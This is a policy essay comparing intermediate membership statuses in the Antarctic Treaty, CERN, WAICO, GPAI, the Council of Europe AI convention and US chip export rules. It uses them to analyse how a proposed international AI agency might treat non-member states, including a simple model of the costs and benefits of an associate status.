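The twelve states that first signed the Antarctic Treaty have a permanent right to take part in its decisions, even if they stop doing research. Under Article IX(2), a state that joins later has this right only while it shows its interest in Antarctica by "conducting substantial scientific research activity there". The article gives two examples, setting up a research station and sending an expedition, but sets no minimum for either.

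States with decision rights are called consultative parties. They meet once a year and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Non-consultative parties have agreed to respect the treaty and the decisions made under it, but have no part in making those decisions. They could not attend the meetings until 1983 (Pannatier, 1994, *Acquisition of consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty*). They can now attend and join the discussion, so they have an observer's rights and many of a member's duties.

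In April 2026 the treaty had 58 parties, 29 of them consultative, according to *The 48th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting (ATCM 48) (Results)* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The other 29 had no vote, and only 15 of them sent delegates to that year's meeting in Hiroshima. Of the 46 states that joined after the founders, 17 have gained consultative status, most recently the Czech Republic in 2014, according to *Attainment of consultative status by parties to the Antarctic Treaty* (Hughes, Gray and Ager, 2024). The rule has therefore allowed many states to gain a vote, though none has used it successfully for more than a decade.

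### Who decides what is substantial

The treaty doesn't say who judges whether a state's research is substantial. Read literally, Article IX(2) seems to give a state its vote as soon as it has done enough research. The question first came up in 1977, when Poland applied after building a station. Britain thought the existing parties should decide whether to admit Poland. The United States thought they should only acknowledge that Poland had met the test, according to Shibata (2024), a specialist in polar law at Kobe University. The parties adopted the American wording but also decided that all of them must agree to the acknowledgement.

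Lawyers still disagree about what this means. Shibata holds that a state has a legal right to consultative status once it meets the scientific test, with no other condition. *Achieving Consultative Party Status* (2017), an editorial in the journal *Antarctic Science*, concludes that the supporters of a discretionary test won. The difference is small in practice, because an applicant has no vote unless its right is acknowledged.

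In 1987 the parties agreed that an applicant should describe its past research, its plans and the institutions that would carry them out. They set no minimum budget or number of publications. At various times they also asked the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research, the international body that coordinates Antarctic science, for its opinion on the quality of applicants' research. It refused each time because the task was too political.

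Without a fixed standard, the parties have been strict with some applicants and lenient with others. India became a consultative party in September 1983, 24 days after it joined the treaty. The parties accepted Brazil on the same day. Neither country had a station, though India had sent expeditions since 1981. Pannatier attributes the leniency to the two countries' influence in the developing world, at a time when the treaty was under attack at the UN. The parties could not agree on Ecuador's application in October 1989, so Ecuador opened a station in March 1990 and became a consultative party that November.

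The Netherlands also failed to gain consultative status in 1989 and succeeded in 1990, but without building a station. Its scientists worked with other countries' expeditions, and it planned to rent part of a Polish station. Since then a station has not been strictly necessary, although three of the next five successful applicants still built their own, according to *Demonstration of “substantial research activity” to acquire consultative status* (Gray and Hughes, 2016).

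Hughes and colleagues find that the very low research output the parties accepted more than 20 years ago no longer seems to be enough to gain a vote. Existing members do not have to meet the higher standard. The Antarctic Treaty makes a later member's vote conditional on continued research, but it has no procedure for checking that the research continues. Because decisions require consensus, a member would also have to agree to its own removal.

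### Malaysia's campaign at the UN

Malaysia led the criticism of this system. From 1983 the General Assembly debated the "Question of Antarctica" every year, and developing countries argued that the continent was part of the common heritage of mankind. Malaysia's ambassador, Zain-Azraai, objected that the consultative parties alone could make decisions, that they claimed to regulate everything that happened in Antarctica, and that no other body could review what they did. Some critics wanted to replace the treaty with a universal regime like the one for the deep seabed.

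Pannatier considers most of this criticism unjustified. He points out that any UN member can join the treaty, and that states with direct experience of Antarctica had managed it peacefully for more than 30 years. That is a good defence of letting the governments that send scientists run a scientific programme. It is a weaker defence of letting them set environmental rules, as another lawyer, Lucius Caflisch, argued at the time, because damage to Antarctica affects states that have never sent anyone there. The same objection would apply to an AI agency that gave votes only to states that do AI research.

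The campaign did not replace the treaty, but it probably helped open the treaty system to more states. In 1983, the year the UN debate began, the consultative parties invited the other parties to their meetings and admitted Brazil and India. Malaysia joined on 31 October 2011, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Evolution of the Antarctic Treaty System*, and could first take part in the discussions at Hobart in 2012. It is still a non-consultative party. After almost three decades of criticism from outside, Malaysia accepted the lower status it had objected to, which suggests that it had come to prefer a seat without a vote to no seat, but does not show that it had come to consider the arrangement fair.

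### Canada, Belarus and Türkiye

Recent applications show that a good scientific record can achieve little without political agreement. Canada applied in 2021. Gray and Hughes had counted 713 Antarctic papers with a Canadian author between 2011 and 2015, against a median of 397 for the consultative parties and 153 for the Czech Republic. Many of these papers had authors from several countries, so the counts overstate what each country did alone, including the consultative parties. But Canada has no Antarctic station, and Russia and China questioned whether its research was substantial enough, according to Opinio Juris' *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (2026).

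Belarus has a seasonal station and sends regular expeditions, but critics doubt the quality of its science, Diplomatic Courier reports. Ukraine, a consultative party since 2004, blocked Belarus mainly because Belarus supports Russia's invasion and cooperates with research institutions in occupied Crimea, according to Ukraine's National Antarctic Scientific Center. Ukraine cites Article X of the treaty, which concerns activities in Antarctica that conflict with the treaty's principles. On Shibata's reading of Article IX(2), Ukraine's objection is not a valid ground for refusal.

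The Canadian and Belarusian applications became linked. Ukraine blocked Belarus, and China and Russia blocked Canada, according to Daily Maverick (2026). The Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communique* (2025) recorded no consensus on either application at the 2025 meeting in Milan. Both failed again in Hiroshima in May 2026, as did Türkiye's. The Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg* had judged that Türkiye seemed to come close in private negotiations.

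Accounts of the Hiroshima discussion differ. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) states that the meeting considered each candidate "on its own merit". The Odessa Journal's *Antarctic Treaty backing for Ukraine-led protected sites*, which relies on the Ukrainian centre, reports that India wanted the parties to accept all three or none. The discussions were closed, so outsiders cannot check how far India's position affected the result.

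Politics does not explain every refusal. Venezuela's application failed in 2016, well before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the parties advised it to do further work and apply again. Still, research is necessary but not sufficient for approval. If an AI agency copied this rule, China could block Taiwan even if Taiwan passed a test based on chip production.

### CERN's price list

CERN's criterion is much clearer. Each full member pays a share of the budget based on its national income and has one vote in the Council, the laboratory's governing body. In 2010 the Council opened membership to countries outside Europe and set the present terms for associates.

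A CERN associate pays at least 10 percent of what it would owe as a full member, and no less than one million Swiss francs a year. The table compares associates with full members and observers.

| | Full member | Associate | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual payment | Full share, based on national income | At least 10 percent of the full share, with a minimum of one million francs | No membership fee |
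| Council | Attends all sessions and votes | Attends most sessions, without a vote | Attends open sessions, without a vote |
| Staff posts for its citizens | Fixed-term and permanent | Fixed-term posts and fellowships | No general right |
| Contracts for its companies | May bid freely | May bid, up to a limit linked to its payment | No general right |

Ireland became an associate member of CERN in October 2025, at a cost its government put at about €1.9 million a year. If that is the 10 percent minimum, full membership would cost about €19 million a year. As an associate, Ireland can have its officials follow the Council's work, and its graduates can apply for jobs at CERN. Irish companies can also supply CERN, but the limit on contracts would probably keep them from winning a major part of a new accelerator. A government that mainly wants training for its engineers may find this better value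 than full membership.

Countries that want to become full members of CERN can first become associate members in what CERN calls the pre-stage to membership. They start by paying at least a quarter of the full contribution, and their payments then rise in steps. The stage is meant to last two to five years, after which the Council decides whether to admit them. Israel took a little over two years and Estonia about three and a half, but Serbia took seven and Slovenia eight. Cyprus entered this stage in 2016, the year before Slovenia, and was still in it when Slovenia became a full member in June 2025. Admission requires a unanimous vote, so paying more does not guarantee it. Even so, four countries have become full members this way since 2010, while the Antarctic Treaty has gained one consultative party.

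CERN's Council decided in 2010 to stop granting new observer status and to offer states associate membership instead, but the United States and Japan remained observers. The United States had contributed $531 million to building the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest accelerator, and its detectors, far more than most members. It chose what to pay for, and its physicists could use the machine even though it had no vote in the Council. The Council can also suspend an observer quickly, as it did with Russia in March 2022.

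CERN can admit outsiders for a small fee because they do little harm to its members. An extra physicist from Ireland costs the other members almost nothing, and nobody needs to inspect Ireland. An AI agency would need access to American laboratories more than American money, so a fee would be a poor substitute for inspection.

CERN's minimum would also be hard on small states. Barbados has an economy of roughly seven billion dollars, so its share as a full member on CERN's scale would probably be less than the one million francs it would have to pay as an associate. An AI agency could use CERN's percentage without the minimum, and let poorer states contribute expertise or incident data instead of money.

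### What an AI agency could measure

A capability test for an AI agency would need a measure, and each candidate would favour different states.

| Measure | States that would do well | How a state could improve its score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train models | United States, China | Train larger models | Rewards the activity the agency wants to restrain |
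| Data-centre capacity | United States, China, Malaysia | Host more data centres | Counts machines that foreign companies own and control |
| Chip production | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Build factories | Excludes nearly every other state |
| Safety research | United States, Britain, Canada | Pay for research and testing | Someone has to judge its quality |

Training compute is the measure closest to what people mean by frontier capability. Basing votes on it would give them to the states whose developers create most of the risk, which is useful if those states accept inspection in return. But the agency could not easily check the figures before it had inspectors in place. Better training methods would also let developers build equally capable models with less compute, so a threshold written into a treaty would soon need revising.

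Data-centre capacity is easier to observe, because large sites need land, buildings and a lot of electricity. Counting it would also give Malaysia a vote, which counting compute used by Malaysian developers would not. But capacity is a poor measure of expertise, since a country can have many data centres and no one able to test a model. Gray and Hughes found a similar problem in Antarctica when they compared the number of beds at each country's stations with its scientific output. Papers per bed ranged from 0.29 to 41.3, and the Netherlands, which borrowed British facilities, had the highest figure.

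Chip production would be the hardest measure to manipulate, because a factory for advanced chips takes years to build and needs suppliers in several countries. It would give status to the states that could help the agency track computing power. But used alone, it would exclude Britain, Canada and most other states with useful expertise.

### Would a capability test encourage a race?

If a vote in the agency depends on building powerful AI, states might plausibly build more of it to get the vote, but the size of the effect depends on what the vote is worth. Let B be what a state expects to gain from frontier capability apart from the vote, C the cost of building it, and V the value of the vote. The vote changes the state's decision only when C is greater than B but less than B + V.

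The United States and China already expect B to exceed C, for commercial and military reasons, so a vote would give them little further reason to build. For Barbados, C is so high that no vote could justify it. The test would mainly affect states in between, which can almost justify a national AI programme and might start one if it also brought influence. A large race for votes is unlikely, because a frontier training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more and few governments would pay for one mainly to get a seat.

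Antarctic stations were cheap enough that governments built them to gain a vote. Ecuador opened its station within six months of failing to get one, and by the early 1990s the accessible South Shetland Islands were overcrowded with stations, some of which produced little science. If an AI agency set a low threshold for status, governments might likewise pay for a modest national model or a half-used data centre to meet it. This would waste money, create more sites to inspect and do little to advance the frontier.

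A moving threshold would be more dangerous than a fixed one, which gives a state no reason to go further once it has passed. If the agency reserved votes for the five states with the most training compute, each would have to keep up with the others to stay in the group. The IAEA also uses a relative test when it reserves Board seats for the most technologically advanced states, though governments have had much stronger reasons than a Board seat to build reactors. A requirement to remain "at the frontier" of AI would also make states keep advancing, even without a ranking, because the frontier moves within months.

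Copying the wording of Article IX(2) could make this worse. A state would keep its vote only while it continued to do substantial frontier work, so a government that paused a risky training programme could lose its vote for doing what the agency wanted. The Antarctic parties have avoided this problem by never enforcing the condition. An AI agency should leave the condition out, or state explicitly that a state cannot lose its vote by slowing down.

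### Counting safety research instead

A test based on safety research would change what states build to qualify. If Canada wanted a vote, it could fund better methods of evaluating models, and other countries could use the results whatever Canada's motive. Some of this work would still help developers make their models more capable, because techniques that make a model follow instructions safely also make it more useful. States would therefore still have some incentive to advance the frontier, though less than under a compute test.

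Counting papers would be a poor way to measure such research. Gray and Hughes found no significant difference in citations per paper between consultative parties, non-consultative parties and states outside the treaty. For small countries, one paper can distort the average. A single climate study raised Saudi Arabia's average from about nine citations per Antarctic paper to 46. A government could also relabel existing research as safety work. The agency would do better to count things that others can use and check, such as a test that several laboratories adopt or a vulnerability that a developer confirms.

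Small states would need a way to qualify through shared work. Gray and Hughes also measured Antarctic papers as a share of each country's total scientific output. Denmark's share was 0.185 percent, slightly above the consultative parties' median of 0.181 percent. An agency could similarly consider what share of a country's AI research concerns safety. It could also follow the Dutch precedent and count work in another country's laboratory, so that Barbados would earn credit if two or three of its specialists helped to test a model in London.

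An independent body would still have to decide which applicants qualify. The Antarctic scientific committee's refusal suggests that the agency should appoint a panel in advance and publish the standard. The panel's decision could take effect unless two-thirds of the members voted against it, so that no single state could block a qualified applicant. This rule would probably have given Canada a vote under the Antarctic Treaty, and perhaps Belarus too, despite Ukraine's objection. Members that want the power to veto hostile states would have to weigh it against the risk that their rivals would veto friendly ones.

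## Intermediate status in today's AI bodies and in proposals for an agency

Several international bodies already deal with AI, and some have rules for states that are not full members. None of these bodies can inspect a data centre, so joining one commits a state to far less than joining the proposed agency would. American controls on chip exports have come closer to inspection, and for a few months in 2025 they divided the world's countries into three groups.

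### WAICO: open to any state

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. No country formally announced that it would join until 29 signed the founding agreement a year later, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam then signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported.

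The WAICO agreement creates a Council to take decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. Any state may join. The Council may also grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China. WAICO therefore provided for observers from the start, although Hofmann and colleagues expect new organisations to be slow to do this.

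Full membership of WAICO appears to involve few duties. Its main tasks are training, joint research, matching countries that need AI technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. The Kazakh news site Zakon.kz reports that WAICO will deal only with civilian uses, and that Kazakhstan wanted to learn from other members and narrow its technological gap with them. None of these aims requires a member to admit inspectors, so a poor state has little reason to choose observer status over membership.

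Observer status would be more useful to a state that could join but does not want to be seen siding with Beijing. The list of 37 members that SESEC published includes none of the OECD's 38 members. South Korea or Germany might want to follow WAICO's plans for AI standards without joining a Chinese-led organisation. They would be observers by choice, as Switzerland once was at the UN. Beijing would be very unlikely to let Taiwan become an observer.

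WAICO probably had no observers in November 2026, because it was still being set up. Beijing Daily reported that the Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the WAICO agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to ratify it. Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Klerk, a Russian site for accountants, gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it, so it may have confused the two.

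The 37 members on the list have roughly 40 percent of the world's population, not nearly half, as a Chinese research exchange body estimates. China accounts for more than two-fifths of the members' combined population. SESEC notes that most members have limited technology of their own and asks whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or spread Chinese standards. Formal rights in the Council will not settle that question, just as they did not in the OECD's tax negotiations.

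Malaysia was among the first 29 signatories of the WAICO agreement. Nothing in WAICO's published aims would stop Malaysia from opening the data centres in Johor to another organisation's inspectors. But it is now a full member of one AI organisation and would compare any lesser status elsewhere with that. Kenya and South Africa signed the WAICO agreement and also supported the Norwegian-Finnish appeal for stronger oversight, so joining WAICO does not mean a government has rejected other plans.

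### The Global Partnership on AI: conditions for entry, equality inside

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) sets conditions for entry and gives every state that meets them the same standing. Canada and France led its creation, and 14 countries and the EU launched it in June 2020 to support research on the responsible use of AI. The OECD hosted its secretariat and also ran its own AI work for many of the same governments. In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, GPAI and the OECD combined their AI work under GPAI's name.

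The merged partnership began with the OECD's 38 members and six other countries that already belonged to GPAI: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. All 44 take part on an equal footing. India has a much better position there than in most of the OECD, where its participation depends on what each committee offers it.

States that want to join GPAI must commit to the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, and the existing members decide whether to admit them. The recommendation contains non-binding principles on human rights, transparency, safety and accountability, which many governments can easily accept. China endorsed a G20 version in 2019 that drew on the OECD's text, but it was not a GPAI member at the time of the merger.

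Members have equal status in GPAI, but only the OECD Council can revise the recommendation, as it did in May 2024, and India has no seat there. India can help write guidance on how to apply the principles but has no vote on changing them. This limit would be serious in the proposed AI agency, because states outside the council would still have to follow its safety standards.

WAICO can accept almost any applicant because adding a member to a training programme does little harm to the others. An agency that writes safety standards has more reason to set conditions, since a state that does not intend to apply the standards could join to weaken them. But the agency then needs something to offer states that fail to meet its conditions, a problem that WAICO largely avoids through open entry.

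States can currently belong to both GPAI and WAICO. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia were in GPAI at the merger and signed the WAICO agreement two years later. Serbia had hosted GPAI's summit in Belgrade in December 2024. Dual membership is easy while neither organisation holds many secrets. If one of them held confidential test results, its members would probably worry more about Serbia's seat in the other.

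### Observers at the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, let non-members help write a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, and its preamble recognises the value of cooperating with states that are not parties to it (Council of Europe, 2024).

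Eleven non-member states and the EU took part in the negotiations. Five of the states (the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and the Holy See) are permanent observers at the Council of Europe. The other six were Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. Australia had no observer status in the organisation, although *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* calls it an observer state. The non-members could speak and propose wording in the negotiating committee but could not vote.

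The United States changed both the procedure and the text. Euractiv reported in January 2023 that the committee had moved the drafting, at the United States' request, into a group open only to potential signatories. This excluded the civil society organisations that had been following the talks. The United States did not want its negotiating positions to become public.

The change to the text concerned companies. An early draft covered AI systems developed and used by public bodies or private companies. American negotiators wanted the convention to apply to governments and let each state decide whether to include its companies. The EU wanted companies to remain covered. Under the compromise in Article 3, every party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party can either apply the convention's obligations or take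 "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. The United States could therefore join without passing a law that binds its AI developers.

The convention also lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. Several European governments wanted this too, so the exemption was not due to the observers alone.

The United States had influence over the convention on AI because European governments knew the convention would be much less useful without it. That influence owed little to its rights as an observer. Peru had the same right to speak, but no comparable change to the text is associated with it. If an AI agency gave the United States and Barbados identical observer seats, the United States would probably have more influence there too.

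Observers gained one advantage that did not depend on their power. Non-member states that took part in the negotiations, such as Peru, have been able to sign the convention since it opened for signature. Other states, such as Barbados, must wait until it is in force and then need an invitation, which any party can block. For a small state, this may be the best reason to send a delegate to the talks on an AI agency, even one who says very little.

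Parties from outside the Council of Europe will have seats in the conference that oversees the convention and will have to contribute to its costs. Amendments, however, need the approval of the Committee of Ministers, where only Council of Europe members sit. Non-member parties therefore have no vote on adopting an amendment, though they can refuse it.

The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed that day, as did Georgia, which joined WAICO in 2026. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. Signing does not oblige a state to apply the convention. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and a year after it opened no signatory had ratified it. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU ratify it (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council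 Decision*, 2025). European governments had accepted weaker rules for companies in order to get an American signature, without knowing whether ratification would follow.

### Three groups of chip buyers

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled how many advanced AI chips each country could buy. The rule was a national export control, so no other state had voted on it or agreed to its terms, but the status it gave countries mattered more to some of them than a seat in an international body.

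| Group | Countries | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No national limit |
| Middle | About 120, including Barbados, India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland and Switzerland | About 50,000 chips per country for 2025 to 2027, with larger amounts for approved companies |
| Bottom | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | In effect, none |

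The limits in the table are in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year did not count towards a country's limit, so the rule would hardly have affected Barbados. It would have affected Malaysia, because 50,000 of these chips, with their servers and cooling, use roughly 70 megawatts of power, less than some single sites in Johor are designed for.

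A middle-group country could get more chips in two ways. Its government could sign an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security, which would double the national limit to about 100,000 chips. A company based there could also apply for approved status, which would let it buy up to about 320,000 over two years. Approved companies had to meet US security standards, report on their data centres and let US officials visit the sites. A Malaysian operator could therefore have accepted inspection in return for chips without Malaysia joining any agreement.

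The rule put Taiwan in the top group with Japan and Britain, a status that its chip factories would justify. Washington could do this because it was classifying export destinations and did not have to decide whether Taiwan was a state.

States in the middle group objected at once. Poland, a NATO member, complained that it had less access than other American allies. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the top group, and two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The division also fitted badly with the EU's single market, in which a company can serve Polish customers from a data centre in Germany. Washington had explained the top group in general terms but had not published criteria that Poland could work to meet.

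Chip and cloud companies objected too. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that the limits would push middle-group countries towards Chinese suppliers. His company wanted to sell to those countries, but the risk was real, because governments planning large data centres needed to know they could buy chips for years to come.

The administration justified the rule by arguing that chips sold to one country can end up in another and that a Chinese developer can rent computing power abroad. An AI agency that inspected only its members would face the same problems.

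The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to start. The Commerce Department said the rule damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It also cited the burden on American companies, and Nvidia had lobbied hard against the rule, so the states' objections were not the only cause. That week President Trump announced AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both in the middle group. Rich states with something to offer Washington could now negotiate their own terms. Poorer states in the group no longer faced a national limit, but they also lost the published terms for raising it.

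Because the United States withdrew the rule so early, no one knows whether governments would have accepted closer controls in return for double the limit. The rule remains the clearest example of how chip exporters could reward cooperation with inspectors. An agency that used this method would do better to publish the conditions for each group and let a state move up when it met them.

### Pax Silica's guests

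The Trump administration's own arrangement for chip supply, Pax Silica, is looser. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to make the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres, less dependent on China. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed a non-binding declaration with the United States. The Netherlands took part without signing, and Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD contributed as guests.

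Taiwan and the Netherlands, the two participants the supply chain could least do without, were not among the declaration's first signatories, so signing was a poor measure of how much a participant mattered to the project. Taiwan has the chip factories, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In January 2026 Taiwan and the United States issued a separate joint statement on the declaration, which let Taiwan support it without signing alongside states that do not recognise Taiwan.

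An AI agency could use the same method to involve Taiwan in tracking chips. Taiwan would have to give the agency legal access to records of which factory made a chip and who bought it, so a statement of shared aims would not be enough.

Pax Silica has also let outsiders join quickly. India was not at the first meeting, which led to criticism from the opposition in Delhi, but it signed ten weeks later, in February 2026. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had signed in January. They could join this quickly because the declaration imposes no binding obligations. India's accession suggests that a state can move up quickly when the leading member wants it to, but it is little guide to how long a state would wait to join a body with inspectors.

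### What the agency proposals offer non-members

Proposals for an AI agency usually focus much more on the agency's powers than on the states that stay out. Some would punish non-members, and a few would share benefits with them. Hardly any set out a status between membership and exclusion with defined rights and duties.

The most developed early plan, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies or individual models. It would check whether a state's AI rules and its enforcement of them met an international standard. Certified states would ban imports of goods from uncertified states if AI had played a part in making them, and could also refuse to sell those states chips. The organisation could make both measures a condition of certification.

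A state is either certified or uncertified under this plan, with no intermediate status. The plan's import ban would be much harder to apply now than in 2023 because AI is used in so much more ordinary work. Customs officers in Bridgetown, for example, could not tell whether someone had used an uncertified model to design an imported pump.

The plan borrows partly from the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, which does have an intermediate status. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Most of the others belong to one of nine regional bodies, which are its associate members. Barbados, for example, has no seat in the task force, but it belongs to the Caribbean body, which can attend the meetings and speak for the region.

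This did not protect Barbados from the task force's penalties. From February 2020 to February 2024 it was on the "grey list" of jurisdictions under closer monitoring because of weaknesses in their controls. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that listing reduces a country's foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. A certification system for AI could put similar pressure on states that had no vote on the standards. Regional associate status would still be worth copying, because it could let Caribbean governments share their few specialists. The AI agency could also publish a middle list of states that were correcting named faults, and not restrict their trade while they did so.

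The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023, would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a ban on such work everywhere else and share the benefits among themselves. A non-member state would be subject to the ban but have no claim to the benefits, so it would have a strong reason to join if the founders let it. If they refused, it would have a reason to help a developer evade the ban.

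Other proposals treat outsiders as recipients of AI's benefits. *Chips for Peace*, which Cullen O'Keefe published in Lawfare in 2024, describes a group of states led by the United States and its allies. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home and share the benefits widely, especially with states that would otherwise gain little. They would also use their control of the chip supply to stop non-members from undercutting the rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests a separate partnership of governments and companies to bring AI to poorer countries, similar to international vaccine programmes. Barbados could receive computing power or model access under either plan, but it would have no say in what it received, and the donors could later change or withdraw their support.

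*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a 2025 paper by MacAskill and Hadshar of the research group Forethought, examines Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites. Eleven countries founded it in 1964. Their votes depended on how much they invested, which gave the United States a majority at first. Membership later grew to more than 100 countries.

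Intelsat also sold capacity to countries that had not joined. The Soviet Union ran a rival system and stayed out until 1991, yet from 1978 Intelsat satellites carried part of the hotline between Moscow and Washington. An AI project could sell access to its models on similar terms, and a paying customer with a long contract would have more secure access than a recipient of aid. But an advanced model is much more dangerous than a telephone circuit, because a customer might use it to attack a bank, so the project would need some check on what its customers did.

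The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published the strictest recent draft in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022, and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, keep it in a declared facility and let inspectors verify its use.

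The draft treats non-members mainly as a danger. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superhuman AI, the members may take measures to stop it, whether or not it has joined, including sabotage by cyberattack and, in the extreme case, military strikes on its hardware. The draft's rationale is that one uncontrolled project anywhere could defeat the purpose of the agreement. This supports inspecting every state, but it does not require every state to be a full member. The draft has no observer or associate status for states that would accept inspection alone.

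The draft agreement's low threshold would also affect states that earlier seemed to have nothing to inspect. A cluster of 16 H100 chips costs roughly half a million dollars, which a university or a bank in Barbados could afford. If one bought a cluster, Barbados would have to register the machines and open them to inspection, which would strengthen its claim to a vote on the rules. Malaysia might accept inspectors but not the agreement's limits on research. Under the draft it would have to accept both or stay out, and if it stayed out, members would have no agreed right to send inspectors into Johor. A separate inspection agreement on the IAEA's model would let Malaysia accept inspectors without the research limits.

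The newest official initiative, the Norwegian-Finnish appeal, leaves the terms of membership for later negotiation. Governments that want an intermediate status could still propose one before anyone drafts a treaty.

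## Does an intermediate status bring states in or let members take on less?

A simple argument for giving an AI agency a status between membership and exclusion is that some states will refuse the full duties of membership but accept lighter ones that still reduce the risk from AI. On this argument, the lighter status also won't draw away states that would otherwise have become full members.

The argument depends on all four claims. If every state would accept full duties in time, the agency does not need a second status. If the states that refuse full duties also reject light ones, none of them will take up the second status. If the duties are so light that they change nothing, the agency gains participants but no safety. The claim about would-be members is the easiest to overlook, but a status meant for outsiders may also appeal to states that were ready to become full members.

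### An example with three states

Suppose, for example, that full membership brings three states, A, B and C, a benefit of 10 each. It also places burdens of 3, 8 and 12 on them respectively, because inspection and regulation would disturb their industries to different degrees. A gains 7 by joining and B gains 2, so both join. C would lose 2, so it stays out.

The agency then adds an associate status with a benefit of 5 and a burden of 1, so each associate gains 4. C joins as an associate. A remains a full member because it gains 7 from full membership, but B gains only 2 from it and becomes an associate. The agency now has three participants instead of two, but only one full member.

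If associate status is worth 2.5 instead, an associate gains 1.5. That still brings in C, and B stays a full member because it gains 2 from full membership.

| State | Gain from full membership | No associate status | Associate status worth 5 | Associate status worth 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | Member | Member | Member |
| B | 2 | Member | Associate | Member |
| C | −2 | Outside | Associate | Associate |

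The general condition compares what an associate gains with what the most reluctant member gains. Let V be the value of full membership and C* its cost to the most reluctant state that would still join. Let v and c be the value and cost of associate status. The status brings in outsiders without losing any members when

0 < v − c < V − C*

In the example, V − C* is 2 and c is 1, so any value of v between 1 and 3 works.

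A real agency would find it much harder to hit this range. Among nearly 200 states, a few would probably gain almost nothing from full membership, so even a modest associate status would tempt them away from it. The agency would also have to guess how much of a burden full duties would be for each state, and governments have reason to exaggerate that burden. Once a lighter status exists, a state that could accept full duties may claim that it can't.

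The founders could widen the range by reserving more valuable benefits for full members, such as guaranteed help after an attack. They could also make it worse to stay outside. Suppose members refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders, which leaves C worse off by 1. C would now accept an associate status with a benefit of 0.5 and a burden of 1, because it would lose 0.5 as an associate and 1 as an outsider. B still wouldn't want associate status on such poor terms.

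A stronger penalty changes the result again. Suppose C loses 3 by staying outside. If the agency offers only full membership, C will join, because it loses only 2 as a full member. Adding an associate status would then let C take on less than it would have accepted without one. An agency that can impose heavy penalties on outsiders therefore has less reason to offer a lighter status.

### Why the agency should count computing power

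The number of participating states is a poor measure of success because states have very different amounts of computing power. Suppose state A has 50 units of computing power in its data centres, B has 40 and C has 10. Full members open all of their computing power to inspection, and associates open half.

| | Participants | Full members | Computing power open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No associate status | 2 | 2 | 90 |
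| Associate status worth 5 | 3 | 1 | 75 |
| Associate status worth 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 95 |

The generous status adds a participant but reduces the computing power open to inspection by a sixth. If B instead had 10 units and C had 40, inspectors could examine 60 units without an associate status and 75 with the generous one, so more computing power would be open to inspection even though the agency lost a full member.

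If associates open a share s of their computing power to inspectors, the agency gains access to s times what the newcomers have and loses access to (1 − s) times what the members that step down have. When associates open half, inspectors see more overall only if the newcomers have more computing power than the members that step down. When associates only attend meetings, s is zero, and the status can reduce what inspectors see but not increase it.

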